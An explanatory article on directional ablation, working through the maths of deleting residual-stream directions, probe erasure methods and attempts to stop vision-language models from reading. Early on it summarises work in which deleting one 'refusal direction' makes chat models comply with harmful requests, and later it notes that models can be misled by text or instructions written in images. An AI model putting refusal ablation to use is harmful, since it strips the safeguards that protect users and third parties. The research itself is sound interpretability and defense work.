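# Can a Few Linear Directions Carry a Whole Capability of a Neural Network?

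## What does it mean to remove a capability by deleting directions?

Directional ablation is a technique for studying neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and other current AI systems. A researcher deletes one or more directions, which make up a small part of a network's internal activity, while the network runs, then measures what it can still do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, deleted one direction out of thousands from each of 13 chat models, and the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, suppressed the reading of text in photographs by deleting a handful of directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, deleted one or two directions in two models, which then did no better than guessing at whether an argument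 was valid.

These abilities may not be located in those directions, even if they disappear when the directions are deleted. The deletion is simple enough to work through by hand, which shows what it can remove.

### The residual stream

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. For each token the model holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. So the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation.

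*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The layers do all the processing, using their weights (the numbers learned in training), and pass results to later layers through the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. The stream's vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models that Kean and Boix-Adsera studied, has 36 layers and 4,096 entries per token.

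Just as three numbers specify a point in a room, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. An activation's component along a direction measures how far the activation extends that way, and is computed by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. A direction usually mixes many entries. No single entry is special, because rotating the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

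Two independent directions span a plane. In general, k independent directions span a subspace of rank k, which is the set of all points reachable by combining them.

### Deletion and retention

The standard way to delete a subspace is projection:

h' = h − UUᵀh

Here h is an activation with d entries, and U is a matrix with d rows and k columns, whose columns are k directions at right angles to one another. The product Uᵀh gives the components of h along those directions. Multiplying by U turns the components back into a vector, the part of h that lies inside the subspace, and the subtraction removes that part.

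With d = 3, h = (3, 4, 2) and a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5. The part of h along u is 5 × u = (3, 4, 0). Subtracting it leaves h' = (0, 0, 2), which has no component along u, so deleting u again would change nothing.

A different input might produce the activation (0.6, 0.8, 2), whose component along the deleted direction is 1. The deletion turns this activation into (0, 0, 2) too. Before the deletion, a later layer could distinguish the two inputs by their components, 5 and 1. Afterwards, it receives the same vector for both. Losing this distinction is the operation's only effect. The earlier layers still compute it, and the later layers still have the weights to use it.

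Setting a component to zero can be a rough intervention, because zero may be a value that the model never meets. If the component along u normally hovers around 2, an activation with 0 there is abnormal, and the later layers may misbehave for that reason alone. A gentler variant sets the component to its average. With μ for the mean activation over ordinary text, it reads:

h' = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

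where I is the operation that leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose μ = (1.2, 1.6, 1), whose component along u is 2. Then h = (3, 4, 2) becomes (1.2, 1.6, 2): the component along u drops from 5 to the usual 2, and the rest stays.

Retention is the reverse. It keeps what lies inside the subspace and sets everything else to the average:

h' = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

In the example, retention gives (3, 4, 1). The component along u is still 5, and the third entry is set to its mean. In Qwen3-8B, retention at rank 2 holds 4,094 of the 4,096 dimensions at their mean. Deletion tests whether a task needs the subspace, and retention tests whether the subspace is enough for the task. Kean and Boix-Adsera use both tests and compute the mean μ from text unrelated to any of their tasks.

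Researchers must also decide where to delete the directions. Arditi and colleagues delete a direction at every layer and every token, so no layer can put it back. Kean and Boix-Adsera delete at one layer and let the later layers run as usual. Those layers can write along the deleted directions again if the missing content can be recovered from what remains, so if the capability collapses after a one-layer deletion, that also means the later layers did not restore it. Arditi and colleagues also show how to build the every-layer deletion into the weights, by applying the same projection to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edited model behaves the same as the original with the deletion applied at every layer as it runs.

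### How researchers find the directions

The method that needs the least compute compares two averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least side effect. The method yields one direction. That direction also reflects any other average difference between the two sets of prompts, such as topic or tone, so its quality depends heavily on how well the sets match.

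Pairs give a tighter comparison. Steinberg and Gal took 315 photographs containing text, made a copy of each with the text painted out, and subtracted the copy's activation from the original's, which mostly cancels whatever the two pictures share. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, followed by further directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones and accounting for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The researcher deletes the top few directions. At layer 17 of one model, the first component accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences.

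A difference of averages and principal component analysis can give different results. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, a step that *The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes in its formula. If the appearance of text shifted every activation by exactly (3, 4, 0), the difference of averages would be (3, 4, 0), but principal component analysis would find no direction, because the shift doesn't vary from pair to pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that ranking directions by variance, unlike taking a difference of averages, requires a way to measure length and angle in the activation space. A different measure can give a different ranking.

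The third method learns the subspace by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train the networks, which changes a set of numbers in many small steps, each lowering some measure of error. Kean and Boix-Adsera start from a trial U, keep only the part of the model's activations that lies inside that subspace, and measure how far the next-token probabilities drift from those of the intact model. They then adjust U to shrink the gap, over 1,600 steps of 16 prompts each, and repeat the search at different ranks to see how few directions suffice. This method has an advantage over averages and principal components, which are computed from the activations alone, because it also uses the activations' effect on the model's predictions. But the search can settle on any subspace that preserves the answers, including one that only carries an already computed answer to the output.

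### How little a few directions hold

Suppose we pick the k directions at random. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of an activation's components along any full set of d perpendicular directions add up to its squared length. Because the directions are random, each accounts for 1/d of that total on average, and k of them account for k/d. For five directions out of 4,096, that is about 0.12%. Only about one in a thousand random five-dimensional subspaces would account for more than half a percent.

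Deleting five random directions therefore barely changes an activation, so the model should perform about as well as before. If deleting five chosen directions removes an ability, something about those five must be special. This is why a careful study also reports a matched random control, in which a random subspace of the same rank is deleted.

The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because chosen directions can hold far more of the squared length than random ones. In the worked example, u held 25 of the 29 units, where a random direction would hold a third on average. (The 72.9% that Steinberg and Gal report is instead a share of the variance in the differences between paired activations.) Squared length is also a poor measure of importance, since a layer multiplies its input by its weights, and large weights can make a small component decisive. One direction is enough to carry the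 answer to a yes-or-no question. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper on how transformer layers communicate, found that some models write information into low-rank subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in the early language model GPT-2. Such narrow channels seem to be ordinary. It is more surprising that deleting one sometimes leaves a model with no other route to the answer.

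### Concepts, capabilities and dispositions

Three kinds of thing can go missing when a direction does.

A concept is a property of the input or output that the model represents, such as the language of a text. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, looked for a subspace that encodes language in a model trained on 104 languages. Years before the recent work on logic, they compared deleting the subspace with keeping only that subspace. They expected words to separate less by language in the first case and more in the second.

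A capability is something the model can do, such as multiplication, as measured by its success on a family of tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues count a capability as present when the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly.

A disposition is a tendency to use or withhold an ability. Refusal is a disposition, since a chat model that declines to write a defamatory article can usually write one, and does so when the refusal direction is deleted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and describes mathematically how they differ from capabilities. In its model, the chance of success on a task always rises with capability, but it peaks when a propensity is within a certain band and falls on either side. The width of the band depends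 on the task. Suppose a system that prefers red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest bias toward red costs a dollar. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger bias does no harm.

A study that removes refusal has thus found a way to control what the model will do, which is weaker evidence about where any skill resides. Even a lower score on a skill test may not show that the model has lost the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length treatment, borrows the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. It gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but still assigns the right probabilities to the alternative answers. A deletion might destroy an ability, or it might only disrupt how the model handles the instructions or the answer format,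 and researchers need separate tests to tell which happened.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Early evidence for the idea that networks store concepts as directions came in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a small language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. The pattern did not always hold. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

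The current form of the idea dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They also proposed superposition, in which a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each concept present contributes one vector. If that holds, deletion makes sense, since one can subtract one term and leave the others. Under superposition, the others also lose a little, because their directions are not exactly perpendicular to the deleted one.

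The evidence for linear representation is good for some concepts and bad for others. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries) could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the probe classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead. The model did represent the board linearly, but under a description the researchers had not thought of at first. Days of the week lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. As Yao and colleagues note, a circle needs two dimensions, but a plane is still a linear subspace, so a rank-2 projection can delete it.

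In the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong version of the claim, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The circles already cast doubt on the strong version. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a feature that turns out not to be a direction was not one of the "some". They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data in each study, and to state whether they claim that the feature is readable from the activation or that the model uses it.

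None of this applies to whole capabilities, because the hypothesis concerns values that an activation holds, such as a language, a gender or the owner of a piece. A capability such as multiplying two numbers is a process that turns some values into others, and the weights of many layers carry it out. A direction in the residual stream can carry an input to that process, its result, or a signal that triggers it.

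Balasubramanian and colleagues' results suggest that a direction can trigger a capability without containing it, although their Master Key Hypothesis holds that capabilities themselves exist as directions. They took the average difference between a model's activations with and without a prompt to reason step by step, translated it into the activation space of a second model, and added it there. With a direction from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the 9-billion version went from 3.0% to 60.1% on school mathematics problems without any prompt to reason. In the opposite transfer, the small model went from 5.8% to 9.5%. The small model scores only 13.3% when explicitly asked to reason step by step, so its direction is very unlikely to have supplied the larger model's skill. The direction seems to have triggered reasoning that the larger model could already do. Balasubramanian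 and colleagues likewise conclude that the method can elicit a dormant capability but cannot introduce an absent one. If adding a direction can switch on an existing capability, deleting one may switch it off without removing it.

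## How can one tell whether the capability is gone?

Suppose a researcher deletes a few directions and a model's score on one-digit arithmetic falls from 95% to 10%. The model may have lost the numbers it was adding, the sum it had computed but not yet output, or the instruction to reply with a digit. The deletion may also have left the later layers with abnormal activations. All of these produce the same score, and telling them apart takes five further checks.

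If the capability is gone, the score should fall to chance, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 10% for a choice among ten digits. If the score stays well above chance, the model can still get the answer some other way. If it drops well below, the model is probably no longer answering in the right format. To compare tasks with different chance levels, researchers use the relative drop, (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance). A fall from 95% to 60% on yes-or-no questions is a relative drop of 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78.

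Control tasks should survive. The most useful ones match the target task in length and answer format and differ only in the capability.

Deleting a random subspace of the same rank at the same layer should do little harm. This control matters more as the rank grows. A handful of random directions out of thousands hold almost none of an activation's squared length, but 100 out of 128 hold 78% of it on average, and deleting that much would break most models regardless of what the directions represented.

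Removing directions found on one set of questions should also disable the capability on questions with different wording, names and subject matter.

Finally, a new probe trained on the activations after the deletion should fail to detect the property that the task depends on. The old probe cannot be used for this test because it relies on the deleted directions.

### Collapse next to the output

A deletion can pass the first four checks for a reason that has nothing to do with the capability. The output layer of a language model holds one vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is w · h, its product with the final activation h. If a question allows two answers, A and B, the model prefers A when w_A · h exceeds w_B · h, that is, when

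(w_A − w_B) · h > 0

The choice depends only on the component of h along one direction, the difference of the two output vectors. Take w_A = (1, 2, 0), w_B = (1, 0, 2) and h = (5, 3, 1). The scores are 11 and 7, so the model answers A. The difference of the output vectors is (0, 2, −2), and deleting that direction from h leaves (5, 2, 2), which gives both answers a score of 9. Every other input also ends in a tie. A choice among ten digits depends on nine differences, w₁ − w₀ up to w₉ − w₀, so deleting at most nine directions makes all ten scores equal. (Real models normalize h just before this step. That changes which directions matter but not how many.)

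Deleting the direction that separates the two answers can make a capability look lost on any two-option question, whether it concerns logic or the capital of France. The score falls to chance, tasks with other answer words survive, deleting a random direction does no harm, and the effect transfers to new questions that use the same two answers. Only the refitted probe might show that the capability remains, by reading the correct answer from some other direction. A collapse is therefore stronger evidence of a lost capability the further the deletion is from the output. Changing the answer labels also helps, and this check comes up again with logical inference.

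### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

A trained probe is only one way of reading a property, and there are usually others. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes them in turn:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it does not respond. This deletes the directions it used.
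3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than always naming the most common class.

In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier could separate strongly male-associated words from strongly female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before INLP. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier reached only 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85%. INLP guarantees only that linear classifiers will fail. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the information.

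Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added a test of behavior in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to erase grammatical properties from the activations that feed the word-prediction layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could detect with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet erasing that property left word prediction at 94.2%, so a property can be easy to read from a layer that doesn't use it.

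Elazar and colleagues also tested for collateral damage. They gave the model back the erased labels, retrained the layers after the deletion, and checked whether performance recovered. It recovered completely for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, such as subject and object. Erasing grammatical relations had therefore destroyed other information too, which is unsurprising because INLP had deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries.

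*LEACE* (2023) shows that far fewer will do. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure, and the method rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. (The theorem measures success by a convex loss, the kind of error that ordinary probe training minimizes.) For a property with two values it is therefore enough to delete one direction, and for k values at most k − 1. The formula is

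r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that lies along the differences between class averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the class averages equal. This edit changes the activations less than any other linear edit that makes them equal. To erase part of speech from BERT, *LEACE* lowered the rank of the activations by 17, while twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360.

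A simpler related method, mean projection, deletes the differences between class averages without the rescaling. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The number of directions a study deletes therefore depends heavily on its method and is a poor measure of how many directions the property occupies.

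The erasure method can also change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments. When they erased grammatical relations with INLP, word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the matching random deletion lowered it further, to 4.7%. Random deletion also did more damage than INLP for fine-grained part of speech. When they instead erased grammatical relations with mean projection, which removed 41 directions, accuracy fell to 79.5%, against 94.0% for random directions. With LEACE it fell to 86.8%, against 93.7%. So BERT's last layer does use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by roughly 7 to 15 points, and most of the 85-point drop under INLP came from removing other information.

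Making the class averages equal does not remove all the information that linear methods can use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other. Suppose class A always has the value 0, while class B has the value −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so ordinary probe training finds nothing. Yet a cutoff at −0.5, which a neural network can easily apply, sorts 87.5% of cases correctly if the classes are equally common.

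### Refitting the probe

Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. They conclude that the model needed the property if accuracy drops, and didn't need it otherwise. Jiang argues in *Refit the Probe* (2026) that neither conclusion follows, and gives a two-number example.

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), where y is 1 or −1. A probe might use only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a refitted one can read y perfectly from the second entry. If the later layers read only the first entry, the network fails the task although y is still present. Its performance doesn't change if they read only the second, even though the task depends entirely on y.

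One deletion can remove both copies, however. The class averages in this example are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which differ along (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction turns both into (0, 0). Deleting the probe's direction fails because a probe can succeed without using everything that distinguishes the classes. Arditi and colleagues instead found their refusal direction by taking a difference of averages, and deleting it makes the averages equal at the layer and token position where they computed it.

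Jiang tested how often the problem arises in practice, using three tasks in which a model must track something along a sequence. In parity, the model reports after each binary digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token swaps or rotates three objects, and the model identifies which of the six possible arrangements they are in. In the bracket task, it gives the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10. Jiang trained five kinds of small four-layer network on each task, with activations of 128 entries: a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 (newer designs that update a running state token by token), and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang trained each combination from four different random seeds, for 60 runs in all.

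After one probe direction was deleted, the refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. For the transformer on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after. The models' behavior was a poor guide to whether the information remained. On brackets, the deletion reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third, although a probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, Jiang reports losses of at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives 19% and 32% for small Mamba and transformer models on parity, so the size of the loss is unclear. In larger models, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, deleted language subspaces and found that refitted probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

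Jiang's corrected test uses INLP to remove directions until a probe falls to chance or the procedure reaches a set limit. It then deletes the subspace spanned by those directions while the model runs, and compares the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same rank. In the small networks, deleting the INLP subspace caused relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task for parity and permutations, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces.

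Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M. Both have 768-entry activations, and Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions. The figures are averages over four seeds, with the standard deviation given where it is large.

| Task | Model | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before and after | Relative drop | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
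| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 ± 78 | 98.1%, 53.8% | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 ± 2 | 98.0%, 63.5% | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 256 | 98.5%, 42.0% | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 256 | 98.7%, 49.2% | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

On parity, deleting the chosen directions did far more damage than deleting random ones, but erasure was mostly incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out, and Mamba's figure of 255 directions mostly reflects the budget limit. Results also varied so much between seeds that Pythia's average on parity is a poor guide to any single run. On bracket depth, where chance is 9.1%, probes could still recover a good deal of information after 256 deletions. Random deletion also lowered Pythia's score by 0.42, since 256 directions are a third of the space.

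The figures of 140 and 255 also don't show that parity occupies that many directions. Parity has two values, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, deleting one well-chosen direction would be enough to stop linear probes from detecting it. Jiang did not try LEACE or mean projection, so we don't know whether these models would fail after that single deletion or recover parity nonlinearly.

The result also depends on the layer where the directions are deleted. Jiang deletes at the first layer where a probe comes close to its best accuracy. For parity in the pretrained models, that was one of the last three layers in Pythia and one of the last two in Mamba. In the small networks, it was the last layer for nearly every parity and permutation run. Little remains after that except the output layer, which is itself a linear readout, so erasing everything a linear probe can find there is almost certain to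 break the task, as described above. The large drops on parity are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The small transformer on bracket depth provides better evidence, because the deletion came after the first of four layers. Deleting 32 chosen directions there caused a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones.

One of the small Mamba runs on parity is hard to explain. INLP removed 23 directions at the last layer, which brought the probe to chance, yet the model solved the task as well as before. Only normalization and the output layer follow, so very little nonlinear computation remained that could have recovered parity. A flaw in the probe seems as likely an explanation as a hidden nonlinear code.

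Jiang found two more problems with deleting a probe's direction. First, activations may hardly vary along that direction, so deleting it removes almost nothing. This happened in Mamba-130M on parity, where deleting one direction reduced performance by 0.02%. Second, the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the layer where deletion hurts performance. On bracket depth, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last of the model's 24 layers, where deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the same operation reduced it by 46%.

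If a refitted probe succeeds, the information survived, but the model may be unable to use it. In the two-copy example, a model whose later layers read only the first entry can't do the task after the deletion. The second copy of y is still there, however, and with a little further training those layers might come to read it. Whether such a capability counts as gone depends on whether anyone can retrain the model.

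### Dormant pathways

Even a complete and repeatable collapse can mislead about where a capability is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries x to the output, because h₁ has a weight of zero and h₂ is always zero, despite its strong connection to the output.

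Deleting the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along h₃, removes (x/2, x/2, 0) from h and leaves (x/2, −x/2, x). The output becomes 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0 for every input. The network loses its one ability because the deletion gives h₂ a value that it never normally has, and this cancels the signal from h₃. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the deleted direction carried x to the output. Deleting h₁ alone or h₂ alone would reveal the mistake, because neither deletion would change the output. A refitted probe would also reveal it, because x is still in h₃.

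Makelov and colleagues studied the effect mainly through patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with its value from another input. They gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences that it had to complete with a name. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, the right name is "Mary". They trained a direction inside the eighth layer so that patching it would make the model favor the wrong name. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Replacing all the hidden values at that point slightly strengthened the right answer, so GPT-2 probably didn't keep the information there.

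They found the same with x − (vᵀx)v, an operation similar to projection except that v may have any length. It could make a larger GPT-2 model give a false answer to a factual question, but the effect disappeared once they removed the part of v that does not change the layer's output.

The residual stream is less prone to this. That layer of GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden values, which feed a stream of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect at all and can be used in spurious combinations. By contrast, everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the stream. A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained there removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it, and still removed 127.5% when they kept only the part that the relevant later components read. Most of the deletions in studies of reading, refusal and logic are in the residual stream.

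Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply the same diagnostic to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct one in the tiny network. With an input of 1, patching in the value 5 along h₃ gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching only the part of h₃ that affects the output gives 1.8, so the correct direction fails the diagnostic too. Wu and colleagues also point out that the trained direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think a shift in log-odds still matters, because several components may each contribute part of the effect, and three such shifts together would change the answer.

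The objection is right that the diagnostic can't identify a false pathway on its own. But a collapse still doesn't establish a location, since the deletion in the tiny network destroys the copying ability without removing the signal. A claim about location needs evidence that earlier parts of the model write along the direction and later parts read from it. Makelov and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for their residual-stream direction. They identified the components that write to it, and separately computed the direction to which the later components respond most strongly. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and two random directions typically score about 0.03.

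## Can a vision-language model be made unable to read?

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language model processes these vectors together with the tokens of the question. Such models learn to read signs, labels and screens, which makes them easy to mislead. A network may classify an apple as an iPad if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPad" on it, and a model that operates a web browser may follow instructions written in an image. Removing the ability to read would be one defense. Reading is also convenient to study, because a researcher can edit the text out of a photograph without changing the rest.

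### Reading in CLIP

Researchers first tried this on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors, and its training makes the vectors of a picture and a caption similar when the caption fits the picture. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) trained a matrix that projects these 512-entry vectors onto a subspace where a photograph stays close to the name of the object it shows, but not to any word written on it. The best subspace had 256 dimensions. The projection reduced CLIP's accuracy in matching a picture of an English word to the right one of about 20,000 words from 76.3% to 1.4%. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, its accuracy in naming the object rose from 49.4% to 77.2%.

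This projection removed half the space, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. Reading seems to need much less than half the space. Materzyńska and colleagues also trained a projection that keeps reading and discards the rest. With 64 dimensions, it correctly identified the words in cropped photographs 64.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the full vector.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) instead disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. CLIP's vision encoder summarizes the picture in one special token. The method found heads through which this token draws mainly on patches containing text, and stopped those heads from writing to it. This affected 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads, depending on the model. Accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on the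 same kind of photograph without text changed by less than one point.

But the edited models could still read. Their scores on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points, and the three largest still picked the right word from a short list more than half the time. Resistance to misleading text therefore doesn't show that a model can't read. The same caution applies to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which reports that weakening selected pathways in a vision encoder cut the success rate of misleading text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Hufe and colleagues tried a simple alternative to deletion, running a text detector over each image and blurring whatever it found. All five CLIP models resisted misleading text better with the blurring than after the deletion.

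Vision-language models are harder to stop from reading, because the language model usually receives the vectors of all the patches, and any of them can carry text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found text-related heads by another method. Deleting the influence of these heads raised one CLIP model's accuracy on mislabeled objects from 53.4% to 76.2%. When the researchers silenced such heads for every patch in the vision encoders of seven vision-language models, the average gain was at most 1.7 points, and in the two InternVL models it was 0.2 points or less.

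### Painting out the text

Steinberg and Gal worked inside the language model. They computed their directions from 315 first-person photographs of signs, labels and screens, taking the top principal components of the differences between the originals and copies without text. They then deleted these components at every image and text token while the model answered questions about the text in other photographs. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text or was itself part of that text.

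The experiments covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, InternVL3.5-4B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. In Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting the first component at layer 17, which accounts for 72.9% of the variance, lowered reading accuracy by only 32.0 points. Deleting three components lowered it by 41.2 points, five by 53.6 and ten by 54.6. A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

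Removing more directions did not always do more damage. Removing five directions at layer 18 alone lowered performance by about 70 points (Steinberg and Gal give both 69.6 and 72.7), but removing five at each of layers 17, 18 and 19 lowered it by only 56.2. This may be because Steinberg and Gal computed each layer's directions from the intact model. Removing directions at layer 17 changes the input to layer 18, so the information about the text may then leave layer 18 along other directions.

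In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting five directions at layer 17 left 42.3% accuracy. Steinberg and Gal report about 20% for the 4-billion model and suggest that the larger model's wider residual stream stores text more redundantly. The gap is probably smaller than they report. Another of their deletions lowered the 4-billion model's accuracy by 86.1 points, so its intact accuracy was at least 86.1%, and a loss of 53.6 points would leave at least 32% rather than 20%.

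Painting over part of an image does not by itself explain the effect. Two other ways of hiding the text produced directions that lowered the score by 67.8 and 64.2 points. When Steinberg and Gal instead painted over random boxes without text, matched to the text boxes in number, size and shape, the resulting directions lowered the score by 0.1 points.

They also applied the directions from the first-person photographs to two other datasets: OCRBench, which includes regular, irregular and artistic text, and InfoVQA, which consists of infographics. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in points, and the layer where it occurred.

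| Model | First-person photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | 62.4, layer 26 | 20.0, layer 26 | 72.0, layer 26 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | 69.6, layer 18 | 30.8, layer 30 | 22.0, layer 4 |
| Phi-4 (32 layers) | 44.3, layer 8 | 4.0, layer 1 | 18.0, layer 10 |
| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | 75.3, layer 2 | 69.0, layer 2 | 29.0, layer 17 |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the directions transfer in every model. That holds for InternVL on OCRBench and for the smallest Qwen model on infographics, but a 4-point loss in Phi-4 is hardly an effect, especially since it is the largest loss from editing any layer. The most sensitive layer also differs between benchmarks, so someone who wanted to stop Qwen3-VL-4B from reading text in general would not know in advance whether to edit layer 4, 18 or 30.

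### What else the models lost

Steinberg and Gal tested three abilities that the deletion should leave intact: counting objects, judging spatial relations, and answering general questions about real-world photographs. For each model, the table shows accuracy before and after the deletion they highlight.

| Model | Deletion | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
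| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 directions, layers 17–19 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 directions, layers 17–19 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 5 directions, layer 12 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 3 directions, layer 8 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1 direction, layer 2 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

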